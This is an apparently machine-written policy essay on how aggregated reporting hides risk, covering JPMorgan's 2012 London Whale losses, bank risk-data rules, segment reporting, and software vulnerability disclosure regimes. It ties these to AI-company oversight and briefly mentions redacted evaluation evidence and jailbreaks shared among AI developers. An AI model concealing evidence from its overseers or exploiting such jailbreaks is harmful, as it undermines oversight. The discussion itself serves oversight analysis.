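Airport-wide traffic totals hid the danger on one runway. A bank's totals can hide even more, because a bank can bet on prices rising or falling, and the two kinds of bet largely cancel when added together. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost about $6.2 billion on a portfolio of such opposing bets. A Senate subcommittee later obtained the bank's emails, recorded phone calls and risk reports, so outsiders can trace the figures from the traders to the regulator.

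### Consolidation and netting

A large bank is legally a group of hundreds or thousands of companies. Accounting rules require the parent company to publish consolidated accounts, which treat the group as one company. Accountants add up the subsidiaries' assets, debts and income, then cancel whatever the companies owe or sell to each other. Suppose an American bank lends $5 billion to its British subsidiary, which lends the money to property developers. The group's accounts show $5 billion of property loans and no internal loan. Cancelling internal items is sensible because a group can't owe itself money, and a company that counted sales to its own subsidiaries could inflate its revenue without limit.

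But the internal loan matters to anyone who depends on just one of the companies. If British property prices collapse and the subsidiary fails, the American bank may lose its $5 billion, and its depositors would have needed figures for the separate companies, not the group's accounts, to see that risk. When the financial crisis began in 2007, many banks could not efficiently or accurately total their main exposures for the whole group, a legal entity or a line of business, according to Forvis Mazars' *Risk Data Aggregation & Risk Reporting* (2024).

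Netting, which offsets positions against each other, sometimes reflects a contract. If a bank owes a trading partner $90 million and the partner owes the bank $100 million, the two may have agreed to settle only the difference if either fails. The bank then has only $10 million at stake. In their risk reports, however, banks also net positions in different assets whose prices usually move together. This relies on a forecast that the prices will keep moving together, which can be wrong.

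Suppose a bank buys $10 billion of fund A and bets $10 billion against fund B, which holds similar assets. Its net position is zero.

| Price changes | Result on A | Result on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall 3% | −$300 million | +$300 million | 0 |
| A falls 3%, B falls 1% | −$300 million | +$100 million | −$200 million |
| A falls 3%, B rises 1% | −$300 million | −$100 million | −$400 million |

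If each fund's price typically moves by σ in a day, and ρ is the correlation between the two (1 if they always move together, 0 if their movements are unrelated), the typical daily gain or loss on the pair is

s = Nσ√(2(1 − ρ))

where N is the size of each side. With N at $10 billion, σ at 1% and ρ at 0.98, s is $20 million. If the correlation falls to 0.5, s rises to $100 million, although the bank has not made a single trade and its net position is still zero. A bank with only $10 million on each side would also report zero, with a thousandth of the risk.

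Banks try to capture this with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss they should exceed on only a small share of days. At the 95% level, which JPMorgan used, that share is about one day in twenty. If price changes follow a bell curve, VaR at this level is about 1.65 times s, or $33 million at the higher correlation and $165 million at the lower one. VaR is much better than a net position, but it depends on the correlation the modeller chose, usually from past prices. It also gives little information about how large the loss might be on that one day in twenty, or about what happens when a position is so large that trying to sell it moves the price against the bank.

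### How the portfolio grew

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. From 2007 it also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The bank described these trades, called the synthetic credit portfolio, as insurance because they would make money in a recession, when many of its loans would go bad.

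*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published in March 2013, reports that the portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, then to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. These are notional amounts, the face value used to calculate payments, so the bank could not have lost anything close to $157 billion. They are also net of offsetting positions, so the contracts' total face value was higher.

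The last and largest increase began as an attempt to reduce risk. In December 2011 the bank told the CIO to cut its risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to decide how much capital a bank needs. Banks usually do this by selling risky assets. The traders in London instead bought positions that would gain if companies looked safer, to offset those that would gain if companies looked riskier. But the two sides covered different groups of companies and different periods, and the gains on one side did not cover the losses on the other. According to the subcommittee, by the end the portfolio stood to gain on balance if credit improved, so it no longer insured the bank against a recession.

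Other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil the London Whale because of how much he was buying. On 6 April 2012 Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on his trades, and much of the outside world, including the bank's main regulator, first learned from these articles how large the positions were.

### The traders' marks

The traders gave each position a value, or mark, every day. Their contracts did not trade constantly at a public price, so they relied on quotes from dealers, who offer to buy at one price and sell at a higher one. The CIO had normally used the midpoint of the two prices, but from late January it increasingly chose values nearer whichever price made the losses look smaller.

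Moving the marks by an average of just 0.3% of the portfolio's $157 billion would hide about $470 million. The actual difference between the CIO's marks and midpoint prices had reached $432 million by 16 March, according to a spreadsheet that a junior trader, Julien Grout, kept for five days that month. Iksil told Grout on a recorded call that the growing gap was "getting idiotic". The managers who received the daily profit-and-loss figure could not see the spreadsheet or the range of quotes behind each mark.

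The bank's valuation group mainly checked whether the marks fell within an acceptable range. In May 2012, the bank's controller reviewed the marks and calculated that the CIO's losses at the end of March would have been $512 million larger at midpoint prices, but still judged the marks consistent with industry practice. Each mark could fall within the acceptable range even though nearly all of them erred in the bank's favour. Checking the average difference from the midpoint would have exposed this pattern.

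Two groups outside the CIO had better information. The firms on the other side of the trades disputed the CIO's marks, and at one point these disputes totaled $690 million. JPMorgan's investment bank held some of the same derivatives and valued them differently. Both groups supplied independent evidence about the portfolio that a manager could not have got by further analyzing the CIO's totals.

In July 2012 the bank decided it could no longer trust the marks. It reduced its first-quarter revenue by $660 million, which cut net income by $459 million after tax. US prosecutors charged Grout and his superior, Javier Martin-Artajo, with hiding losses. They dropped the charges in 2017 because they no longer thought they could rely on Iksil's testimony, so no court established what the two men intended. But someone chose to change how the CIO valued its positions, and the daily figure did not show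 the change.

### The new risk model

In mid-January 2012, the CIO's trades pushed the whole bank's VaR over its $125 million limit for four days. The bank's most senior executives, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, were notified of the breach and approved a temporary increase to $140 million. They also learned that a new model would soon reduce the CIO's VaR. The model took effect at the end of the month and cut the office's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach although the traders kept adding to their positions.

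A CIO employee had built the model, which ran on spreadsheets that someone had to copy data into by hand. The bank's own investigation later found an error in one of them. The spreadsheet measured a price change by dividing the difference between two values by their sum, but the designer had meant it to divide by their average. If a price goes from 100 to 104, the correct change is 4 / 102, or 3.9%. The spreadsheet calculated 4 / 204, or 2%. The bank thought this had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered VaR. Other features of the model also affected the result, so the error may not explain the whole fall in VaR.

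On 13 April the bank reported that the CIO's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter, but it did not tell investors that the figure came from a new model. On 10 May it went back to the old model and gave the average for the same three months as $129 million. Publishing an average was routine, but the bank chose to leave out the change of model, even though one sentence would have warned readers that they could not compare the figure with earlier ones.

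VaR was one of five main risk measures with limits or warning levels, which the CIO breached more than 330 times between January and April. One limit covered how much the portfolio would gain or lose if the cost of insuring companies' debt changed by a hundredth of a percentage point, and by April the portfolio exceeded it by more than 1,000%. Staff considered this limit out of date and planned to replace it. They may have been right, because a measure that adds up sensitivities to many different companies can mislead, but they kept trading before they had a replacement.

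In February, another measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. One of the CIO's risk managers dismissed the result as "garbage". The final loss came within about $100 million of that figure. The match was partly luck, because the measure estimated losses in a very bad year and was not a forecast. The bank had this information and discounted it, but a regulator who saw only the halved VaR would have had no reason to ask about a possible multibillion-dollar loss.

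### What the regulator received

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan. According to the subcommittee, they learned almost nothing about the synthetic credit portfolio before the press reported on it. The bank did not alert them when the portfolio grew more than tenfold in 2011 or when it tripled in early 2012. At a meeting in late January, the CIO told the OCC that it planned to shrink the portfolio.

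In early 2012 the bank also left the CIO's performance data out of some standard reports. The OCC either did not notice or did not object. It received notices that the CIO had breached its VaR limit but did not follow up. When examiners began asking questions in April, the bank often replied with general assurances and totals that gave them little information about individual positions.

On another occasion, the bank stopped sending the OCC daily profit-and-loss figures for its investment bank, a division separate from the CIO. The OCC told the subcommittee that Dimon had ordered this because he thought it was too much information to give the regulator, and that the reports resumed after about two weeks. These reports would not have revealed the CIO's losses, but the episode shows how much the regulator relied on the bank's willingness to share information.

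Like the NRC's inspectors at nuclear plants, the OCC's examiners worked on site, and they could legally demand almost any record. They missed the portfolio because they didn't know it deserved attention, and the reports that might have alerted them to it either netted it into a larger figure or left it out. "Employee-like access" may not solve the problem at AI companies for the same reason, since evaluators would still have to know what to ask for.

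| Reader | Detail lost through routine reporting | Detail lost through someone's choice |
|---|---|---|
| CIO managers | The range of quotes behind each mark | The move away from midpoint values |
| Senior executives | The size of each side, once netted into VaR | The size of the hidden losses |
| The OCC | The portfolio's share of the office's totals | The portfolio's growth; CIO data in some standard reports |
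| Investors in April 2012 | Daily changes, once averaged over the quarter | The change of VaR model |

The routine loss of detail in the reports made changes to the marks harder to detect, because readers already expected brief figures. If the reports had always shown both sides of the portfolio and its midpoint value, a trader who changed the marks would have had to falsify a second number.

### The bank's account

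JPMorgan publicly admitted to many mistakes. Dimon had dismissed the press reports in April as a "tempest in a teapot", but on 10 May he announced a loss of about $2 billion. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), presented on 13 July, JPMorgan Chase acknowledged that "CIO judgment, execution and escalation in 1Q12 were poor". By then the bank put the portfolio's losses for the year at $5.8 billion, including the restated first quarter. beSpacific's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes*, a summary of a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, confirms that the losses passed $6 billion by the end of 2012, in line with the subcommittee's figure of $6.2 billion.

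In January 2013, the bank's task force published a longer report, which mainly blamed the CIO's traders and managers for failing to tell senior executives how serious the problem was. The task force concluded that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". That month the bank agreed to consent orders, which are binding settlements, with the Federal Reserve and the OCC. JPMorgan Chase told investors that many of the regulators' requirements matched the task force's recommendations, and that it was committed to fixing every problem the regulators had identified. In September the bank agreed to pay American and British authorities about $920 million.

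The bank rejected the subcommittee's most serious charge, that it had misled investors and regulators, and said its senior managers had acted in good faith. Ina Drew, who had run the CIO, testified that members of the London team had concealed losses from her. Both could be true, because executives who receive a false total can pass it on honestly. But concealment by the London team doesn't explain why the bank left the CIO's data out of standard reports or said nothing in April about the new model. People in New York knew at least about the model.

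### Rules for tracing a total

The Basel Committee, through which central banks and supervisors agree on banking standards, published its principles on risk data in January 2013, two months before the Senate report. The committee wrote them in response to the 2007 financial crisis, not JPMorgan's loss. Bankers and supervisors usually call them BCBS 239, after their number in the committee's series. Eleven of the fourteen principles are for banks and three are for supervisors.

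The principles require a bank to total its risks quickly and accurately, and to break the totals down by business line, legal entity, type of asset, industry and region. If a supervisor asks how much the group could lose on Italian property, staff should be able to answer even if no regular report covers the question. Banks must also control the risks of manual processes, including those that use spreadsheets, a requirement that closely matches one of JPMorgan's failures.

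A traceable total would have helped an examiner who asked why the CIO's VaR had halved. The examiner could have followed the bank-wide figure to the CIO, then to the synthetic credit portfolio, and then to the new model. But the trail would have ended at the traders' marks, and tracing can't show whether those were right. A bank therefore also needs someone independent to check the original values.

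Compliance has been poor. The largest global banks had to follow the principles in full by 2016, according to A-Team Insight. In the committee's last full progress report, in 2023, only two of the 31 banks assessed were fully compliant, and no principle had been fully implemented by all of them, according to GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers. The average score, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by 0.03 between 2019 and 2022.

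That average nets rises against falls, so some banks may have moved much more than 0.03 in either direction. GARP notes that the pandemic had caused setbacks. The committee said in its press release, reproduced in The Asian Banker's *Basel Committee reports progress on risk data aggregation principles*, that every bank still had work to do "to attain or sustain full compliance". Even the two compliant banks could therefore slip back, for example after a merger or a change of software.

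The Basel Committee's latest findings, in *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), describe much the same problems. Old computer systems and scattered data make it hard to trace a figure from its origin to its final use. Some banks still struggle to produce accurate reports at short notice, particularly during a crisis or when a supervisor asks about a new risk. The committee suggests that banks practise this in calm periods. It also reports resistance to change and too little attention from senior managers at certain banks.

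This newsletter, published on 6 January 2026, draws on meetings with banks and supervisors but gives no scores, so readers can't tell how many banks now comply. A-Team Insight reports repeated criticism from the European Central Bank, which suggests that progress has been slow at European banks, but the criticism doesn't show how many comply either.

The banks' difficulties are partly due to cost, because they built their systems over decades and inherited others from companies they bought. An AI company has fewer and newer systems, so it could more cheaply link each figure in a risk report to the test runs behind it. Adding those links after ten years of growth would be much harder.

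### When companies had to report by division

BCBS 239 gives detail to banks' managers and supervisors, while investors depend on other rules. In 1997 American accounting regulators issued SFAS 131, which changed how companies break down their published accounts. Under the previous standard, companies reported by industry, but they could define an industry broadly enough to include everything they did. SFAS 131 required them to publish figures for the divisions that their own managers used to judge performance, and IBM went from reporting one segment to reporting seven.

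For one year, companies had to restate their old figures under the new rule. This gave researchers two versions of the same accounts, so any difference came from the reporting, not changes in the business. Berger and Hann (2003), in *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring*, collected the restated figures by hand for 2,999 companies. The share reporting more than one segment rose from 22% to 40%. About a quarter of the companies that had reported as a single business turned out to have several, and less than 2% of the sample reported fewer segments than before.

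The study then tested whether investors already had the information that the old accounts left out. Berger and Hann measured this information by using a simple formula to predict each company's earnings, once from the old segments and once from the new, and taking the difference. Professional analysts' forecasts already reflected some of the information before the companies published it, probably because analysts had other sources. But analysts had not known everything, since their forecasts became more accurate after publication at companies that changed their number of segments.

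Share prices had not fully reflected the new information either. An investor who had seen the new figures a year early would have made money by buying shares where they implied higher earnings and betting against shares where they implied lower ones. There was some evidence that investors had known less about the bad news than the good. If managers are more likely to merge a division's results into a larger total when the division is doing badly, the missing detail will on average be worse than the total suggests.

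The new figures also affected how investors valued companies and how managers behaved. Investors usually pay less for a company with many different businesses than for separate companies in the same lines. Before the change, companies that had hidden how varied their businesses were had only a small discount. Afterwards, their discount was slightly larger than the average for companies that had always reported several segments. Companies that had to reveal larger transfers of money between divisions also cut those transfers the most in the year before their first report under the new rule. Berger and Hann treat this as a sign of better monitoring. That seems reasonable, but the managers may also have been trying to make their first report look good.

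SFAS 131 removed some detail too. Companies with divisions organised by product no longer had to disclose their earnings by region, and many stopped. *Managerial Empire Building and Firm Disclosure* compares these companies with those that continued. Those that stopped disclosing expanded their foreign sales more, earned lower profit margins abroad and had a lower market value. The two groups had not differed in these ways before the new rule, and their domestic business did not differ afterwards. Because companies chose whether to stop, managers who already planned unprofitable expansion may have been the keenest to hide it. That would still be a reason to keep the disclosure, since investors would have lost the figures for the companies where they most needed them.

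Critics had other complaints about SFAS 131. It lets each company use its own definition of profit for a division, so a reader may not be able to compare two companies in the same industry. Managers can decide how to divide shared costs, and may combine divisions they consider similar. Companies also worry that rivals will use segment data against them. Berger and Hann cite research finding that German companies were more willing to publish this data when competitors could do less harm with it.

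Even a clear rule leaves companies some control over what they disclose. The standard requires them to publish the division-level figures that their top managers regularly see, but outsiders don't know which figures those are. A 2025 paper, *Hidden Figures*, studies companies that omit some of the required figures. An investor who finds no figure for a division's research spending can't easily tell whether the company broke the rule or its top managers never looked at that figure.

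Publishing figures for every division would not have revealed the London Whale either. JPMorgan reported the CIO's results as part of a segment called Corporate, together with its treasury, its private equity investments and various central costs. An investor reading that segment's results in April 2012 would have seen figures aggregated two levels above the synthetic credit portfolio and three above the marks.

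## Software vulnerability reports: from vendor to coordinator to government

More detail about JPMorgan's trades would have helped the bank's examiners without putting depositors at risk. In software security, a detailed report of a flaw also shows readers how to break in. Security professionals have therefore developed rules about who gets the details first and when everyone else may see them.

### How coordinated disclosure works

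Suppose a researcher discovers that a home router lets anyone log in without a password if the web address ends in a certain string of characters. Publishing this immediately would warn the router's owners, but it would also alert attackers. The usual practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018) describes in five phases. Someone finds the flaw, then reports it to the vendor, the company that makes the product. The vendor confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is, then develops and tests a fix. Finally, the public learns about the flaw. Until then, the people who know about it keep it secret under an agreement called an embargo.

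A finder who can't reach the vendor, or whose flaw affects many vendors, can turn to a coordinator. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, where Manion managed vulnerability analysis, has done this work since the late 1980s. It belongs to a research centre that the Defense Department funds. Its analysts check the report and decide whether to help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, they may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or they lack time. If they accept it, they contact the vendor, help test the fix where necessary, and notify other companies whose products contain the same flaw.

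CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default of 45 days from the report to publication, whether or not the vendor has a fix. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. The deadline matters because a vendor that could keep a flaw secret indefinitely would have little reason to fix it quickly.

The vendor or CERT/CC then files a record with Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each flaw a number. The US government's National Vulnerability Database takes its entries from that list.

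| | What the finder typically reports | What the CVE record has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Steps to trigger it, often with working attack code | A short description and the type of flaw |
| Products | The versions tested and the set-up | The affected products and versions |
| History | How the finder discovered it, any contact with the vendor, any sign of attacks | Nothing |
| Further reading | Logs, screenshots, suggested repairs | A link to at least one public reference |

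The record is sufficient, in the first section's sense, for the router's owner, who only needs to know which version of the software to install. But a regulator who wants to know which companies wait a year to act on reports can't find out from the CVE list, because a record needn't show when the vendor first heard of the flaw or who else knew during the embargo. Counting records doesn't help either, since the most careful companies may well file the most.

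### Why early secrecy has a better case here

In most of the earlier cases, people received less detail than they could have used to prevent harm. During an embargo, however, most readers can't repair the flaw, and some would exploit it. Manion argues that announcing a problem without a defence gives attackers the advantage. The vendor, who can act on the detail, also gets the finder's full report first. In the invented AI incident, by contrast, the report lost detail each time it moved towards somebody with authority.

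The embargo can also end once most users have installed the fix. Nobody can say when the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report will become harmless. The jailbreaks that Frontier Model Forum members share are an intermediate case, because a company may block one wording of an attack without removing the underlying weakness.

But the delay leaves users exposed. If the router's owner knew about the flaw, they could unplug the router today without waiting for a fix. Attackers may also find the flaw themselves, and then the embargo hides it only from the victims. This is a realistic worry, since different researchers often discover the same flaw at around the same time.

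### Meltdown and Spectre

That happened with Meltdown and Spectre, processor design flaws that several research groups discovered independently. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. This leaves traces in its cache, a small store of fast memory. A malicious program could use these traces to work out the contents of memory it wasn't allowed to read, including passwords and encryption keys. Cloud computing was especially exposed because unrelated customers share the same machines.

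Chipmakers couldn't fix this alone. Most repairs also needed changes to operating systems, and cloud companies had to install them, so more people had to be told.

| When | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm, from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws |
| Within 10 days | Arm's partners that design their own chips |
| Later in the embargo | Selected Intel customers, including computer makers and cloud providers |
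| 3 January 2018 | The public, US-CERT and CERT/CC |
| January 2018 | Arm's partners that manufacture its finished designs |

Project Zero normally allows vendors 90 days, which would have run out around the end of August. It extended the embargo to 9 January because the repairs were complicated. But according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*, outside experts noticed that operating system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw, and the companies published on 3 January instead.

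US-CERT, the team at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that handled computer emergencies, learned of the flaws from that announcement. None of the seven companies that Congress questioned had told US-CERT or CERT/CC beforehand. But Intel had told some Chinese technology companies, as Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government* reported. Security researchers worried that the Chinese government could have learned of the flaws from those companies, but there was no evidence that anyone had misused the information.

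#### What the companies told Congress

In its letter to a House committee, Intel (2018) said it had told only companies that could help protect users, and had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. It had thought the risk to power stations, hospitals and similar infrastructure was probably low, because most industrial control systems don't run unfamiliar software. Intel argued that warning infrastructure operators early would have made a leak more likely without producing a fix any sooner.

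Google let the chipmakers decide whom to tell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*. Arm's chief marketing officer, Joyce Kim, told a Senate hearing in July 2018 that the complexity of the flaws had made this "a very, very unprecedented event". Manion reported that vendors had also cited fairness. A company that sells chips everywhere has to decide which governments deserve a warning, and those governments are also its customers and regulators. Manion did not mention that some of them also run hacking operations and could exploit an unpatched flaw.

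Intel was right that officials couldn't have redesigned a processor, but the government had to respond once the news broke, and it was unprepared. Many organisations had to work out quickly how the flaws affected them. Some of the early patches caused new problems. Manion lists updates that stopped certain AMD computers from starting and a Windows 7 patch that let any user take complete control of the machine. He advised operators of industrial control systems not to install updates without thorough testing. With a few weeks' notice, US-CERT could have had that advice ready on the first day. It could also have checked Intel's assumption about control systems, which DHS knew more about than Intel did.

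The risk of a leak was real, but one more recipient would not have added much to it. Suppose that n organisations know a secret and that each has a chance p of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. The chance that it survives t months is

S = (1 − p)^(nt)

With ten organisations, seven months and an invented leak rate of 1% per organisation per month, S is 0.99⁷⁰, or 49.5%. Telling one government at the start lowers S to 46.1%, while telling it only at the start of the last month lowers S to 49.0%. With fifty organisations from the start, S would be 3%. Companies that have already briefed many customers have little argument against briefing one emergency team near the end. The formula also supports Manion's advice that an embargo should be shorter when more parties are involved.

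Manion knew of no leaks from the DHS teams. Over thirty years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of only a few from organisations that CERT/CC had told privately. CERT/CC works closely with DHS, and a leak to a spy might never be discovered, but the record is still better than the companies' caution implied. Manion considered the process reasonably successful overall, though arguably "tuned too far" towards preventing leaks. He thought a case this large was unlikely to stay secret through a long embargo anyway, and information about it had started to appear in November.

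Senators were less forgiving. MeriTalk reported that Bill Nelson called the failure to tell the government "just baffling and also inexcusable", and that Intel had declined to testify. Maggie Hassan wanted new ways to make federal suppliers notify DHS promptly. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reported that the committee's chairman, John Thune, hoped companies would change without a law.

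Arm later changed its approach. When researchers found a fourth variant of the flaws later in 2018, Arm flew its chief architect from Cambridge to Washington to brief DHS before publication, according to *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (Kim, 2018). A fixed notice period might not have been enough for Meltdown and Spectre. Microsoft has a programme that warns qualifying governments five days before scheduled disclosure, which would have been 4 January, the day after the flaws became public.

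### Automated Indicator Sharing

Coordinated disclosure gives a few organisations a lot of detail. Since 2016, the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme (AIS) has instead sent many organisations a rapid stream of short entries called indicators, such as an internet address that attackers use or an email address that sends fraudulent messages. Taking part is free and voluntary. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency within DHS, runs AIS under a 2015 law.

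A company that sees an attack submits an indicator. CISA's analysts remove personal information and other sensitive details that don't directly concern the threat, then send the rest to participants in machine-readable form. Some indicators come from classified sources. Analysts remove the classified parts by hand, and the background may stay secret even after the indicator is public. A hospital might therefore receive an internet address to block without learning that a criminal gang had used it against three other hospitals that week. If the address also belongs to a service the hospital relies on, staff have to decide whether to block it without knowing how strong the evidence is.

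The DHS inspector general asked 17 participants about this for *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). Eleven said the indicators lacked the context they needed to choose a response, and some had received false alarms or unusable entries. Six had to add information from other sources. Five found the programme effective or helpful. The sample was small, but six of its seven private companies were among those complaining.

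Privacy rules and classification explain only part of the missing context. The inspector general put more weight on how few participants contributed. Only 2 of 188 shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018. CISA had no full-time staff for the programme in those years, and by 2018 its manager could spend only a fifth of her time on it.

#### A total that followed one contributor

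The figures in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) make the programme look very unstable.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The two-year drop in the last column came after a single federal agency, which had been supplying about 9 million indicators, stopped in 2022, so it isn't evidence that attacks declined. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, on the inspector general's 2024 report, says the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. CISA had also paused its efforts to recruit participants that May, without explanation. At least one major organisation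 learned of the programme only through its own research.

The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant, a commercial security platform that supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to everyone and 83% of those in the federal collection. If it supplied the same number of indicators to both, all other participants together supplied about 1.45 million, not much more than the year before. The platform adds another layer of aggregation because it passes on data from its own customers. Its indicators may therefore describe attacks on many organisations, and the total doesn't show how many victims there were.

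The totals probably also count some indicators twice. For 2018, the 2020 report lists 407,831 indicators shared with private organisations and 4 million shared with federal ones, and notes that the federal figure already includes those sent to private organisations. The later report's total for that year is 4,407,831, the sum of the two figures. A reader could notice this only by comparing the two reports.

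It is hard to tell whether less context is missing now. DHS OIG (2022) still found limited progress on the quality of the information CISA shared. For the 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and got ten replies, none from a federal agency. Those who replied found AIS useful, but organisations that had found it useless had probably already left.

The legal basis for the programme is uncertain too. The 2015 law protects companies from being sued for sharing information about threats, but a stopgap keeps this protection in place only until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want it to run until 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a long renewal has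 stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul insists on adding a provision about speech. Few participants contributed even while the protection was secure, so renewal alone won't fill the gaps, but losing the protection would give companies' lawyers another reason to advise against sharing.

### The European Union's reporting chain

The EU has now made some of this compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report severe incidents affecting a product's security and actively exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a malicious actor is already using.

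A manufacturer files its report through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the timetable:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, with general information and a first assessment;
- a final report, due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident.

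The report first goes to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally the one in the country where the manufacturer has its main base. That team must pass the information without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, and ENISA normally receives it as well. For a product sold throughout the EU, 27 national teams and ENISA may receive the report.

The 72-hour notification describes only the general nature of the flaw and the attack, along with the measures the manufacturer has taken and those users can take. The manufacturer also states how sensitive it thinks the information is. It doesn't have to supply attack code, so the chain starts with less dangerous detail than a finder's report to a vendor contains.

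#### When the first recipient may hold back

In exceptional circumstances, Article 16 lets the first team delay passing on a report for as long as strictly necessary on justified cybersecurity grounds, which can include an embargo under coordinated disclosure. The team must immediately tell ENISA that it is withholding the report, why, and when it expects to share it. A 2026 Commission regulation sets more detailed conditions.

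A stricter provision limits what even ENISA receives. It applies if the manufacturer indicates one of three things in its notification:

- as far as anyone knows, attackers have used the flaw only in the first team's country;
- sharing the report would harm that country's essential interests;
- sharing it would itself create an imminent and high risk.

ENISA then learns that a report exists, what the product is, the general nature of the attack, and that someone has raised security grounds. If it suspects a risk to the whole European market, it can recommend, but not require, that the national team release the rest.

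This is better than an unmarked gap, because ENISA knows that a report exists and whom to ask. California's Legislature won't learn even that much about incidents that the state's emergency services office leaves out of the annual report. The second ground is the most worrying, because "essential interests" could cover a case in which a country's own intelligence service wants the flaw to stay unpatched for longer. Officials in the other countries would find it hard to tell that motive from ordinary caution.

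The manufacturer must separately tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If it is too slow, the national teams may do so. Under the Act, filing a report doesn't by itself increase a company's liability, which should encourage companies to be candid.

Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was live by 14 September. National teams have been using it for less than three months, so there is very little experience to judge the system by. ENISA must report on trends every two years, with the first report due in September 2028. If that report gives only totals, one large manufacturer could dominate them, as single contributors did in the American figures.

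### China's 48-hour rule and the danger of a central store

Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The rules also restrict publishing information about a flaw before a fix exists, and forbid sharing undisclosed information about flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier.

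The European rule would not have required Intel to report Meltdown and Spectre at any point during the embargo, because Intel had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting them. A rule like China's would have required Intel to report them to a government in the first week of June 2017.

| | Who must report | What triggers a report | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Nobody | A finder's decision | The vendor or a coordinator |
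| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Attackers are using the flaw, or a severe incident | A national response team |
| China | Suppliers of network products | Any flaw in the product | The industry ministry |

The ministry seems to take the rule seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used free software, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain the code, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the government.

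In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the flaws with other bodies, including one that belongs to the Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage. Microsoft had suggested a year earlier that the rule probably helped explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. That is plausible, but the hackers could also have become more skilled, or defenders could have been noticing more of the attacks.

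A government's collection of vulnerability reports can be dangerous even if the government doesn't misuse it, because someone else may steal it. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had got into its bug database and read about 185 non-public entries. Ten of them described severe flaws that Mozilla had not yet fixed when the intruder read them, and the intruder probably used one to attack Firefox users. A collection covering thousands of companies' products would be worth far more effort to steal.

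In October 2023, while the European law was still a draft, more than fifty security specialists made this objection in an open letter. They warned that reporting unfixed flaws within 24 hours would give dozens of government agencies a running list of them. They wanted companies to report only after a fix was available, and asked for a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attack. The final Act kept the 24-hour deadline.

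The EU's collection should be much less dangerous than China's. It covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows, and a manufacturer can ask the first team to delay passing on the most sensitive reports. The objection still partly holds, because a flaw that one spy agency is using against a dozen targets can do far more harm once criminals learn of it. Leaving out the attack code gives limited protection, since a thief who learned only which product has a flaw, and roughly what kind, would know where to start looking. In late 2017, outsiders had little more information than that when they worked out that something was wrong with the world's processors.

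## Methods for protecting secrets without losing the detail

A thief can steal from a regulator only what the regulator has collected. Much of the detail it needs could therefore stay with the company, provided that somebody records it, nobody deletes it, and the regulator can go there to read it.

### Report templates

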